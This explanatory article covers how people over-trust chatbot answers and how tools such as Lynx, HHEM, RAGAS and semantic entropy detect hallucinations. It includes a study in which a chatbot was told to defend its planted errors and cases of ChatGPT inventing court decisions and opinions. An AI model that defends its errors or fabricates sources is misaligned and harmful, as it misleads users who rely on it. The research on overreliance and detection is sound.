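The warm chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Yazan and colleagues stress that it raised agreement with wrong answers, because only that result is statistically significant. But warmth multiplied the odds of accepting right answers by almost as much, so it probably makes people more likely to agree whether the chatbot is right or wrong. For a typical participant, the coefficients imply that a warm tone raised acceptance of wrong answers from about 35% to 53% and of right answers from about 75% to 85%. These percentages are rough because the statistical model's baselines are imprecise. Participants' accuracy on questions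 the chatbot got wrong was not clearly lower with the warm version (p = .35).

The row for opening AI pages, meaning other chatbots or AI search summaries, is the only one with a hint that users were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Across all six questions, people who opened more of these pages were more accurate, but the number of ordinary web pages they opened made no difference. Yazan and colleagues therefore suggest that a second AI tool may be a good way to check the first.

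The evidence for this is weak. Participants who tended to use other AI tools were more accurate overall (between-person coefficient 0.29), but they did no better on the questions where they used those tools more (within-person coefficient 0.00). Perhaps they were better at this kind of task. The benefit was also clear only when the original chatbot was right, and a second opinion that confirms right answers does little to reduce overreliance.

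Web search was at a disadvantage in this experiment because the researchers looked for questions on which sources conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answer from the most common misleading answer in the search results. One question was which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. The correct answer was Colombia, but Wikipedia's page on the subject ranked Venezuela above it. The inequality's *r* was low because participants who looked for confirmation of a wrong answer could easily find it. Web search should work much better for checking whether a court case exists.

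Only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened came from the chatbot's own links. Kim and colleagues found that people accepted fewer errors when answers came with clickable sources, but this effect may therefore be hard to reproduce where people prefer to run their own search.

### Asking the same chatbot again

The easiest way to check an answer is to ask the chatbot whether it is sure, but this is likely to be a poor check, since the reply comes from the same model that made the error.

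In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a chatbot's answers and logged the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people. The participants ranked survival equipment, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with a search engine open beside the chatbot. In the ranking task, some of those who relied on the chatbot most paused for a long time, typed and deleted questions to it, and then adopted its wrong ranking anyway. Only nine people showed this pattern, and the researchers had told the model to defend its errors, which a chatbot in ordinary use might not do. Still, the pattern shows that hesitation and follow-up questions can precede overreliance.

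In the same logs, some people appeared to put little effort into reviewing answers. While planning the trip, those who relied most on the chatbot pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing it. Those who accepted few errors pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text. They also tended to read the task closely before using the chatbot when summarising the article. These are correlations, so careful people may simply be more likely both to work this way and to accept fewer errors.

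### Replies in everyday conversations

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) looked for signs of users checking answers in real conversations. They took 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message from two collections. ShareChat contains conversations that people shared publicly, and WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from users who agreed to have them collected.

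A language model labelled replies as checking if the user asked for evidence or confirmation, challenging if the user disputed the answer or offered a correction, and accepting if the user carried on without doing either. It excluded about a quarter of the pairs, mostly because they contained no checkable claim or the reply was unrelated or ambiguous. In the remaining 368,644 pairs, 28.7% of replies checked or challenged the answer. One reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the checking and challenging labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

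The other 71.3% is not an overreliance rate, because Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the answers were correct, and much of the acceptance may have been appropriate. The transcripts also don't show whether a user clicked a source, searched the web or asked a colleague before replying. A user who looked up an answer and found it correct would appear to have accepted it without checking, as would one who disbelieved it and changed the subject. The sample also leaves out answers that received no reply. These will often include the last answer in a conversation, which may be the one the user acted on.

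Checking was uneven, as in the experiment with the search button. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, users checked or challenged about 70% or more of the answers. A user who had just questioned one answer was 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, but most of that difference disappeared when Biswas and Lin compared replies within the same conversation. In some conversations users question answers throughout, and one challenge only slightly raises the chance of another.

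Users heavily scrutinized answers in 14.0% of conversations that began with a request for technical help and 5.2% of those about writing. One plausible reason is that users can spot an error with almost no effort when code fails to run, while a false sentence in an essay looks like any other. Features such as hedges, disclaimers and links in the answer predicted the type of reply users gave only slightly better than guessing (0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

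Chatbots often leave most of the checking to users. About 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained an explicit web address. Saying "research shows" without a link makes an answer sound better supported but no easier to check.

In a small audit, only about two thirds of the detected appeals to authority were genuine, which would reduce the 31.9% figure to about 21%. The figure for web addresses is probably too low, because the saved records don't always keep the links that users saw. For example, the Perplexity search service is built around cited sources, but explicit addresses appear in only 0.5% of its saved answers. The gap between the two percentages may therefore have been smaller in the answers users saw than it is in the records.

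### Students who ignored good advice

People can also be too reluctant to accept an answer. In autumn 2023, students in introductory science, mathematics and economics courses at an American university worked on quiz problems with ChatGPT-4 instead of their usual student tutors. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 315 conversations from 182 of these students. Another model, GPT-4o, labelled whether the advice was correct and relevant, and whether the student followed it. Teaching assistants graded the final answers.

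The study's text and notes contradict its results table in places. One note gives 46 cases for a category that has one case in the table, and the discussion counts some students as following advice that they ignored under the study's own definitions. The table adds up to 315 and matches the overall share of students who followed the advice, 52%. Regrouping the table gives these counts, with the number of correct final answers in brackets.

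| ChatGPT's advice | Followed | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 131 (65) | 81 (35) | 212 |
| Correct but irrelevant | 2 (1) | 45 (6) | 47 |
| Wrong | 30 (17) | 26 (9) | 56 |

Students followed correct, relevant advice in 131 of 212 conversations (62%) and wrong advice in 30 of 56 (54%). With only 56 cases of wrong advice, the eight-point difference could easily be chance, so there is little sign that students could tell correct advice from wrong advice.

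Students in the study by Zheng, Hao and colleagues were about as likely to fail after ignoring good AI advice (22% of opportunities) as after following wrong advice (23%). The researchers conclude that students did not rely on AI too much, and point out that more students failed after ignoring good advice (46) than after following wrong advice (13). But good advice was almost four times as common.

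Of the 81 students who ignored good advice, 35 solved the problem on their own. Only half of those who followed good advice got the right answer.

The figures for wrong advice look less reliable. Students who followed it were right 57% of the time, more often than those who followed good advice. Perhaps some of the errors were in steps that didn't affect the result, or GPT-4o mislabelled some conversations. The students were also new to ChatGPT, and 87 of the 182 used it for only one problem, so the study is better evidence about first encounters with a chatbot than about habits in 2026.

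### Court filings and other professional work

Lawyers have stronger reasons to check than quiz participants do, and a citation is easy to look up. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case in which lawyers filed a brief citing six invented decisions, checking was a little harder than usual because the lawyers' research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, when the court and the opposing side questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and filed purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

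Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He based the penalty partly on their failure to correct the record.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of such cases. It had 2,334 entries by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. Cases discovered late could still raise the recent figures.

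Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the entries involve people representing themselves. Checking is harder for them because they may not know where to look up a case or how to read it.

The barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases in Britain by late October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). Journalists searching published judgments from England and Wales found at least 25 from 2026 that involved undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools (Bot Mutiny, *England and Wales Courts*, 2026). In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI had made up.

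Checking a legal citation requires confirming that the case exists and that the filing describes it accurately. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist. The cases were real, but his account of them was inaccurate. He removed the quotation marks without changing the account, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500. To correct it properly, he would have had to read the decisions, which takes far longer than searching for their names. He probably knew the risk, since he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee.

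Similar errors appeared in a report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for Australia's employment department. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist, and in October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee. As with Illingworth's paper, the person who caught the error knew the subject well.

None of these counts gives a rate of overreliance, because nobody knows how many documents people prepared with AI. Charlotin's 2,334 cases would be about 1.2% of 200,000 AI-assisted court filings, but about 0.01% of 20 million. Twenty million may not be far-fetched, since Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

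The database includes only cases in which a court's decision addressed the use of AI. It therefore leaves out AI output that lawyers used without harm because it was right, somebody corrected it before filing, or the error made no difference. It also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. These are probably more often misdescriptions of real cases than invented cases, because a search is enough to expose an invented case, but an opponent who finds a real one may not read it to check the description.

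## How Lynx judges an answer

It takes a person a long time to check a description of a court case against the decision itself. Software can do this in seconds if it has both texts. A RAG system has both because its search program fetches the document before the model answers. Patronus AI, a start-up in San Francisco, built Lynx for such systems.

Lynx is a language model that takes the user's question, the document and the answer, and returns a few lines of reasoning with a verdict of PASS or FAIL. It does not need a correct answer to compare with, and it does not search the web. At the launch, Patronus AI (2024) promoted it for checking answers in real time without human labels. A company could run it on each chatbot answer and hold back those that fail, or run it on last month's answers to see how often the chatbot departs from its sources.

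### The instruction and the output

In *Lynx*, Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) used the same instruction for training and testing. Under this instruction, an answer fails if it adds information that is not in the document or contradicts the document. The question does not count as background information, so if a user asks why a team won a game that it lost, the question does not support an answer that repeats the false premise.

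Lynx writes its reasoning as bullet points before it gives a verdict of PASS or FAIL, and it generates the verdict from text that includes this reasoning. This lets it work through an answer in steps, but a mistake in the reasoning can carry over into the verdict.

Lynx gives one verdict for the whole answer. If one sentence out of twenty is unsupported, the answer should fail, and the developer has to use the bullet points to find the bad sentence. The verdict also doesn't show how likely an error is, so a hospital willing to accept more false alarms to catch more errors could not simply lower a threshold. Somebody who runs the model on their own computer could set one using the probability the model assigns to FAIL, but the standard output doesn't include that probability.

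### A disputed field goal

One of the paper's examples is a report of an American football game that the St. Louis Rams lost to the Kansas City Chiefs. The question is which team scored the longest field goal (a kick between the posts), and the answer is "Rams". The report doesn't state outright which team it was, so a correct judgement takes several steps:

1. The report mentions two field goals, one of 42 yards by Lawrence Tynes and one of 41 yards by Jeff Wilkins.
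2. It calls Wilkins a Rams kicker. It does not name Tynes's team, but his kick comes in a sentence about things getting worse for the Rams, so he must play for the Chiefs.
3. The Chiefs therefore had the longest kick, which contradicts the answer.
4. The verdict is FAIL.

A program that only searched the report for the words of the answer would get this wrong, because "Rams" occurs four times in the report and "Chiefs" only twice.

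### False and irrelevant documents

Now suppose a typing error in the report shortens Tynes's kick from 42 yards to 40, so that the Rams have the longest kick according to the report. If Lynx works as intended, it should pass "Rams", which agrees with the report but is still false, and fail "Chiefs", the true answer.

Ravi and colleagues chose this standard because the documents that users supply may conflict with outside sources. For example, an insurer's new terms may contradict web pages about the old ones, and its chatbot should follow the new terms. A detector that checked answers against general knowledge would flag the chatbot's correct answers as errors.

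The definition also doesn't require the document to be relevant to the question. Suppose the search program fetches a report of another game, in which the Rams did kick the longest field goal. The answer "Rams" agrees with that report, so it should pass. Lynx could not detect the mix-up from its input, because the question refers only to "the game". But even if the question named the opponent and the date, the definition would not require Lynx to fail an answer based on the wrong report.

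Lynx should return FAIL when a document is irrelevant and doesn't support the answer. For example, if the search program fetches an article about stadium parking and the model answers "Chiefs" from memory, the answer is true but adds information that isn't in the article.

| Document | Answer | True? | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate report | Chiefs | Yes | PASS |
| Accurate report | Rams | No | FAIL |
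| Report with the typing error | Chiefs | Yes | FAIL |
| Report with the typing error | Rams | No | PASS |
| Report of another game, in which the Rams had the longest kick | Rams | No | PASS |
| Article about parking | Chiefs | Yes | FAIL |

The paper is less clear about answers that are accurate but don't answer the question. Suppose the chatbot replies that Wilkins kicked a 41-yard field goal for the Rams. The report supports this, yet a reader would conclude that the Rams had the longest kick. Ravi and colleagues write that an incorrect answer counts as faithful if the information in it is consistent with the document, so this answer should pass. But they also want Lynx to consider the question when judging the answer, and by that standard this one should fail, since they fault GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet for passing a correct statement that did not fit the question.

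### Training on planted errors

Ravi and colleagues started with two versions of Llama 3, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. Both versions could already follow instructions. One has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the other has 70 billion. The researchers then fine-tuned both, training them further on a small set of examples. Each example contained a question, a document, an answer, and the reasoning and verdict that Lynx should produce.

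There were 2,400 training examples, and another 800 for checking progress. The 2,400 came in equal parts from four existing collections:

- RAGTruth, which contains answers that language models wrote from supplied documents;
- DROP, a reading test whose questions often require counting or comparing;
- CovidQA, which has questions about scientific articles on COVID-19;
- PubMedQA, which has questions about summaries of biomedical papers.

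In each group of 600, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o add errors to 300 answers. They gave it the question, the correct answer and the supporting text, and asked for a subtle change that would make the answer wrong but still look valid. The error should be detectable only by comparing the answer with the text.

The football answer comes from the test set and was produced by the same method. The correct answer was presumably "Chiefs", which GPT-4o changed to "Rams". In an example about PepsiCo's 2018 accounts, the altered answer gives the ratio of revenue to fixed assets as 3.7%. Revenue was about $64.7 billion, so that ratio would mean fixed assets of roughly $1.7 trillion. GPT-4o may have only added a percent sign.

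The paper defines the altered dataset, D′, as follows:

D′ = {(q, c, x̃, 1 − y) | (q, c, x, y) ∈ D}, where x̃ ~ f_p(q, c, x)

Each item in the original dataset D has a question *q*, a document *c* (for "context"), an answer *x* and a label *y*, which is 1 if the answer is hallucinated and 0 if it is not. The function f_p is GPT-4o asked to alter an answer, and x̃ is the altered answer. The sign ~ means that x̃ is sampled from the answers GPT-4o might give. The formula keeps the question and document of every item in D, replaces the answer with an altered one and flips the label. For the football item, *x* is "Chiefs" and *y* is 0, while x̃ is "Rams" with a label of 1.

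Flipping the label is right only if the original answer was sound. When the original is wrong (*y* = 1), the formula labels the altered answer as sound, but a small change to a wrong answer usually leaves it wrong. This isn't a problem for DROP, CovidQA and PubMedQA, whose original answers are meant to be correct. But RAGTruth already contains hallucinated answers, so the researchers would have needed to select the sound ones before altering them.

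GPT-4o also wrote the reasoning that Lynx learned to imitate. For an altered answer, GPT-4o received the correct answer and a note of the change in its prompt, and had to explain why the altered answer was unfaithful without mentioning either. For an unaltered answer, it had to explain why the answer was faithful. GPT-4o was justifying a verdict it had been given, whereas Lynx has to write its reasons before it gives a verdict. Lynx may have learned to write good justifications better than it learned to find errors, so its verdict can be wrong even when its bullet points are well argued.

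The training was light. The models went through the 2,400 examples three times in batches of 256, which comes to about 28 parameter updates. The paper also reports a warm-up of 100 updates, over which the size of each update grows to its full value. If both figures are right, training ended before the updates had reached a third of that value. Most of Lynx's ability to follow a match report must therefore come from Llama 3, and the fine-tuning mainly taught it what to look for and how to present a verdict.

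### How the researchers built HaluBench

Ravi and colleagues built HaluBench to test Lynx and compare it with other models. It contains about 15,000 items from six sources, each with a question, a document, an answer and a label.

| Source | Documents | Items | Origin of the hallucinated answers | Used to train Lynx? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Wikipedia passages | About 10,000 | Language models that researchers had told to hallucinate | No |
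| FinanceBench | Companies' financial reports | 1,000 | GPT-4o's alterations | No |
| DROP | Short passages, such as match reports | 1,000 | GPT-4o's alterations | Yes |
| CovidQA | Scientific articles on COVID-19 | 1,000 | GPT-4o's alterations | Yes |
| PubMedQA | Summaries of biomedical papers | 1,000 | GPT-4o's alterations | Yes |
| RAGTruth | Documents supplied to language models | 900 | Language models' own errors, which people marked | Yes |

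For each of the four sources with 1,000 items, the researchers drew 500 items at random and left them unchanged, then drew another 500 and had GPT-4o alter the answers. Half of the items from these sources are therefore hallucinated, compared with 160 of the 900 from RAGTruth (18%).

Those 160 are the only hallucinated answers in HaluBench that arose without anybody asking for an error. The others were planted, and they may differ from the mistakes that chatbots make in ordinary use. Some are blatant, such as a HaluEval answer that puts two skyscrapers in Albany when the document places them in New York City. GPT-4o's alterations are subtler, but they are all small changes to a correct answer. A real chatbot may make other kinds of errors, such as merging two documents or adding a paragraph of plausible background.

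Another problem is that GPT-4o altered the answers in both the training and test sets for DROP, CovidQA and PubMedQA, using the same method. The items differ, but GPT-4o's changes may follow patterns, such as swapping a name or reversing a yes and a no. Lynx could do well on these sources partly by learning those patterns, which would not help it detect a chatbot's natural errors.

The results show some sign of this, since the larger Lynx was less accurate on RAGTruth than the Llama 3 model the researchers started from. They then trained another version with 2,000 more examples from RAGTruth. It did better on RAGTruth and slightly worse on four of the other five sources.

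The researchers also had expert annotators check the labels on 200 items, 50 from each of the four sources that GPT-4o had altered. The annotators agreed with the labels on 92% of the items from DROP, 90% from FinanceBench, and 96% each from CovidQA and PubMedQA, leaving 13 labels in dispute.

People later labeled every FinanceBench item, and the researchers used those labels for the test. For the other three sources, the researchers kept the original labels. Annotators had disputed 8 of the 150 items they checked from those sources, or about 5%, so a perfect detector would appear wrong on roughly one item in twenty. The check did not include HaluEval, which supplies two thirds of the benchmark.

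### Later versions and eight types of error

The first 8-billion-parameter version of Lynx could handle at most 8,000 tokens at once, according to Patronus AI. The instruction, question, document and answer together had to fit in roughly 6,000 English words, far too few for a company's annual report. Patronus AI raised the limit to 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, in version 1.1 and kept the same instruction.

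Patronus AI then released Lynx 2.0, another model with 8 billion parameters, which it trained on long documents from fields such as finance and medicine. The company's *Lynx 2.0 Guide* lists eight types of hallucination that the model is meant to detect. The examples here are new and refer to the accurate match report, in which Larry Johnson also ran for a touchdown and Tynes kicked his field goal in the second quarter.

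| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate error | What somebody did, or what happened | "Tynes missed from 42 yards." |
| Entity error | Who or what was involved | "Wilkins kicked the 42-yard field goal." |
| Circumstance error | Time, duration or place | "Tynes kicked his field goal in the third quarter." |
| Coreference error | What a pronoun or similar word refers to | "After Johnson's touchdown run, he kicked a 42-yard field goal." |
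| Calculation error | The arithmetic | "Tynes's kick was two yards longer than Wilkins's." |
| Chain-of-thought hallucination | A step in the answer's reasoning | "Tynes plays for the Rams, so the Rams had the longest kick." |
| Partially grounded answer | Part of the answer has no support | "Tynes kicked a 42-yard field goal in heavy rain." |
| Unanswerable question | The document does not contain the answer | "About 60,000 people attended." |

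The last type helps a little with irrelevant documents, because it makes explicit that an answer should fail when the document cannot answer the question. It does not help with the report of another game, which appears to answer the question.

The types overlap. In one example from the guide, a customer asks a chatbot about a car insurance policy. The document requires several years of experience and proof of driving competence, for which a valid licence is enough. It also excludes anyone who finishes driving school in 2028 or earlier. The chatbot answers that customers need a licence that expires after 2028. The answer should fail however its errors are classified, because it applies the year to the licence instead of driving school and turns one way of proving competence into a requirement. The mistake about the year could count as an entity error or a circumstance error.

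To test version 2.0 on more of these types, Patronus AI added three collections to HaluBench: BUMP, SQuAD and QuALITY, which has long documents. However, the guide's results table leaves out HaluEval, the largest source in the original benchmark, so the average for version 2.0 is not directly comparable with the averages in the 2024 paper.

### Retirement and the remaining copies

Patronus AI has retired Lynx as a product, along with the platform through which customers used it, according to an undated notice on the company's *Lynx* documentation page. The company also retired GLIDER, a small model for grading text by criteria the customer sets, and Percival, which checked records of AI agents' work for faults.

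Patronus AI now makes training data and simulated environments for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The company says it moved in 2025 from evaluating models on fixed datasets to improving agents on long tasks. In June 2026 it raised $50 million for this work. It builds replicas of websites and companies' internal systems so that agents can practise before they use the real ones (Dina, 2026, *Patronus AI raises $50M to stress-test AI agents*).

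Retiring the product does not by itself remove the weights, the parameter files needed to run a model. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Patronus AI lists both original models and version 1.1, which shows about 7,700 recent downloads. It also lists a model whose name suggests an unfinished third version with about 4 billion parameters. Version 2.0 is not among the ten models shown there. If Patronus AI offered it only through its own service, nobody outside the company can run it now.

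People who download the weights need their own hardware. The researchers ran the larger model on eight of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, but the smaller one can run on a personal computer, and Nvidia gives instructions for doing this.

Patronus AI called Lynx open source, but the licence on the original models forbids commercial use, so a bank or hospital company would need Patronus AI's permission to use them to check its chatbot's answers. The researchers released their training data and code, so a developer could fine-tune a newer model in the same way. This would be a small job with only 2,400 examples, but the new detector would learn from the same planted errors.

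## Other ways to detect a hallucination

The many alternatives to Lynx differ mainly in what they compare a chatbot's answer with. Some use a supplied document, as Lynx does, and some search for their own evidence. Others use no outside evidence and estimate the model's uncertainty, either from other answers it gives to the same question or from numbers it computes while generating the answer.

The choice also depends on how much access the company has to the model that wrote the answer. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) divide detection methods into black-box, which need only text; gray-box, which need token probabilities; and white-box, which need the numbers inside the model. Anyone can run a black-box detector on an answer from ChatGPT, but only OpenAI can run a white-box one.

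### A general model as judge

The simplest detector is a prompt in which a developer gives a general language model the document, the question and the answer, and asks it to rate the answer. Sardana (2025), in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, uses a five-point scale and asks the model for a brief explanation before the score. The developer then holds back answers that score below a chosen level.

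This kind of judge needs no training, so the developer can switch to a better model on the day it comes out. Moving a trained judge such as Lynx or Prometheus 2 to a newer model would require repeating the training. Prometheus 2 grades answers against a written description of what deserves each score from 1 to 5.

The prompt determines what the judge tests. Sardana's prompt has the judge rate whether the answer is "good and accurate", so the judge can use its own knowledge. It could reasonably give "Mars" a low score even with the document that puts the 2024 Olympics there. A developer who wants to test only faithfulness has to tell the judge to go by the document, as Lynx's instruction does.

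Each check by a large model acting as a judge requires another call to that model, which has to read the whole document again. Vectara, which sells a competing detector, argues in *HHEM 2.1: A Better Hallucination Detection Model* that such judges are too slow and expensive for many live services. It also warns of an "echo chamber" when a model judges its own output or that of a similar model. Using a judge from a different developer should reduce this risk, though models trained on much the same web text may still share some errors.

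### Small trained classifiers

Vectara's detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), reads the document and the answer and returns only a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the answer is consistent with the document. In Sardana's example, the document is "I am in the United States", the answer is "I am in California", and the score is 0.3. The answer doesn't contradict the document, but nothing in the document supports California.

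Vectara recommends accepting answers that score at least 0.5, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. A developer can choose a stricter threshold, such as 0.8, which isn't possible with Lynx's PASS or FAIL.

HHEM is also much smaller than Lynx. The free version, HHEM-2.1-Open, has about 110 million parameters, compared with 8 billion for the smaller version of Lynx. It needs less than 600 MB of memory and takes about 1.5 seconds to process 2,000 tokens on a standard processor, according to PromptLayer's *Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM-2.1-Open)*. Vectara's leaderboard uses a commercial version, which was HHEM-2.3 when the company published *Hallucination Detection: Commercial vs Open Source*. Both versions accept text of any length, but Vectara says they differ in how much of it they can use effectively.

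Other trained checkers are larger. MiniCheck, which Tang and colleagues trained on synthetic examples, checks whether a document supports a claim. One version has 7 billion parameters. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 has 8 billion parameters and answers yes or no, and developers can have it write out its reasoning too.

A score without reasons is a problem for a bank that must justify its decisions to a regulator. Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) therefore built *HalluGuard*, a model with 4 billion parameters that gives a verdict and a justification citing the document. Developers can turn off its step-by-step reasoning, which should save time.

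A larger model wrote the detector's training claims, one for each of 86,024 web documents. Half of the claims agreed with their document, a quarter contradicted it and a quarter added something it did not contain. In one example of an addition, the document reports that Apple's shares reached a record on strong international sales, and the claim says that demand for the iPhone X in emerging markets helped. The claim may be true, but the document never mentions that phone.

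A model with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion then judged each claim, and the researchers trained HalluGuard to prefer the larger model's response. They discarded cases where the larger model disagreed with the intended label, or where two other models did not both prefer the larger model's response. That left 75,360 training examples, none of which needed a human label. Like Lynx, HalluGuard was trained on errors that a model had been asked to insert.

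### Marking the unsupported words

Kovács and Recski (2025) designed *LettuceDetect* to show which parts of an answer the document does not support. It estimates the probability that each token is unsupported, then joins neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into a marked passage.

In one example from LettuceDetect's training data, a chatbot explains that the third quartile "splits the highest 75% of the data". According to the document, it splits the lowest 75%, or the highest 25%. LettuceDetect should mark only the words "highest 75%".

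LettuceDetect is built on ModernBERT, a model that reads text but doesn't generate it. Its two versions have 150 million and 396 million parameters and can check about 30 to 60 answers per second on a single graphics processor (GPU). The researchers limited the combined length of the document, question and answer to 4,096 tokens, or around 3,000 English words.

They trained it on RAGTruth, which avoids the problem of planted errors, but RAGTruth's answers came from 2023 models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. Sardana points out that a detector trained on the errors of certain models may not work as well when future models make different ones. This applies equally to HHEM, Lynx and HalluGuard.

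### Counting supported statements

RAGAS is a set of measures for RAG systems that Es, James and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Ragas*. Its faithfulness score needs two prompts to a general model. One prompt splits the answer into short statements, and the other asks whether the document supports each of them. The score is

F = |V| / |S|

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number that the document supports.

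*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) illustrates the formula with a document about aspirin. According to the document, aspirin may cause stomach irritation and bleeding, high doses can increase the risk of kidney problems, and allergic reactions are rare. Suppose a chatbot answers, "Aspirin can cause stomach irritation and bleeding. Allergic reactions are rare, and high doses are safe for the kidneys." The document supports three of the answer's four statements, so F = 3/4 = 0.75.

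The list of statements shows the developer which one is wrong, but the score weights them all equally, so the dangerous statement about kidneys lowers it no more than a trivial mistake would. In an answer with twenty statements, the same error would leave a score of 0.95. The average is useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot, but a developer deciding whether to show a particular answer would do better to hold it back if any statement fails.

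Tools that report a "faithfulness" score don't all measure the same thing. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used DeepEval, which checks for claims that contradict the document. The system scored about 0.90 when it had documents, but 0.978 when it had none, because there was nothing to contradict. The RAGAS formula should give an answer zero if no document supports it.

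RAGAS also has two measures of relevance, which help with cases that a faithfulness test misses. For answer relevance, a model reads the answer and writes *n* questions that it could be answering. Software then measures how similar these are to the user's question *q*:

AR = (1/n) × Σ sim(q, q_i)

One such case is the faithful but misleading reply that Wilkins kicked a 41-yard field goal for the Rams. From this reply, a model might guess that the question was "How long was Wilkins's field goal?" The real question was about the longest kick, so the difference should lower the score.

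Context relevance is the share of a document's sentences that a model picks out as crucial to answering the question. If the question is about a particular game, an article about stadium parking should score zero, but a report of the wrong game could still score well because its sentences seem to answer the question.

### Searching for evidence on each claim

To test factuality, a detector needs evidence from outside the supplied document. A typical program works as follows:

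1. A model splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own, replacing "he" with the person's name, for example.
2. The program searches the web or a database for each claim.
3. A model compares the claim with the results and labels it supported, contradicted or unresolved.

This could expose the typing error in the football report if the search finds another report of the game. It also works for chatbots that answer from memory, and it needs no access to the model that wrote the answer. Longer answers take more work to check, since ten claims require ten searches and ten comparisons. The program can run these at the same time, but the user still has to wait for the slowest.

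Alansari and Luqman consider this approach effective against factual errors but extremely sensitive to the quality of the sources. On the earlier question about plant biodiversity, a detector that relied on Wikipedia's page would flag the right answer, Colombia, as a hallucination and accept the wrong one.

Missing evidence is also hard to interpret. If a complete database of court decisions doesn't contain a case, the chatbot probably invented it. But failing to find an obscure person's birthday in a web search is only weak evidence that the chatbot's date is wrong.

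### Sampling several answers

A detector can also look for signs that the model was guessing, such as inconsistent answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, but a user who saw only one of them would not have known that the answers varied.

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for this kind of disagreement. It has the model answer the same question several more times and tests whether the new answers support or contradict the original. If nine out of ten contradict it, the original was probably a guess. The method needs neither a document nor access to the model's internals. *SelfCheck-Eval* includes a simpler version that counts how often the original answer's words, or close synonyms, occur across the samples and treats rare words as evidence against the answer.

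Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how widely a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. A simpler measure based on token probabilities would treat "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" as three different answers, so the model would look uncertain about the fact when it was only varying the wording.

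Their method has three steps:

1. The model answers the question several times, ten in their main experiments. The software picks tokens with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. Another model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. The software computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are.

The formula for semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ p_i ln p_i

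where p_i is the probability of meaning *i*. The standard version estimates it from the probabilities that the model gives to the answers in each group. A discrete version, which *HalluScan* (2026) also uses, takes the share of samples in each group and so needs only text.

Suppose ten answers fall into three groups of 7, 2 and 1. Then

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

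A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The entropy ranges from 0, when all ten answers mean the same thing, to ln 10, or about 2.30, when all ten differ in meaning. *HalluScan* divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which is about 0.35 in this example.

Semantic entropy describes the question rather than any one answer. It would be 0.80 whether the user saw an answer from the group of seven or the one that differed from all the others. SelfCheckGPT would score the second answer as more likely to be a hallucination, because more of the samples contradict it.

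The software can also group answers incorrectly. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave only the year, 1998, and others gave the full date, 1 October 1998. The software put them in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer as a likely hallucination.

Detecting hallucinations by sampling extra answers is slow. Li and colleagues timed detectors on a small 3-billion-parameter model, using one data-centre GPU. Semantic entropy with five extra answers took about 444 seconds for 100 questions, or 4.4 seconds each. Most of that was spent generating the extra answers, and only 0.07 seconds of it went to grouping and scoring. A score based on the token probabilities of the original answer took 4.5 seconds for all 100 questions. Generating the samples in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation.

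The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of samples if most of the answers differ. Ten different answers make 45 pairs, and the software may have to check each pair in both directions. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a method that uses Bayesian statistics to estimate the entropy from fewer samples.

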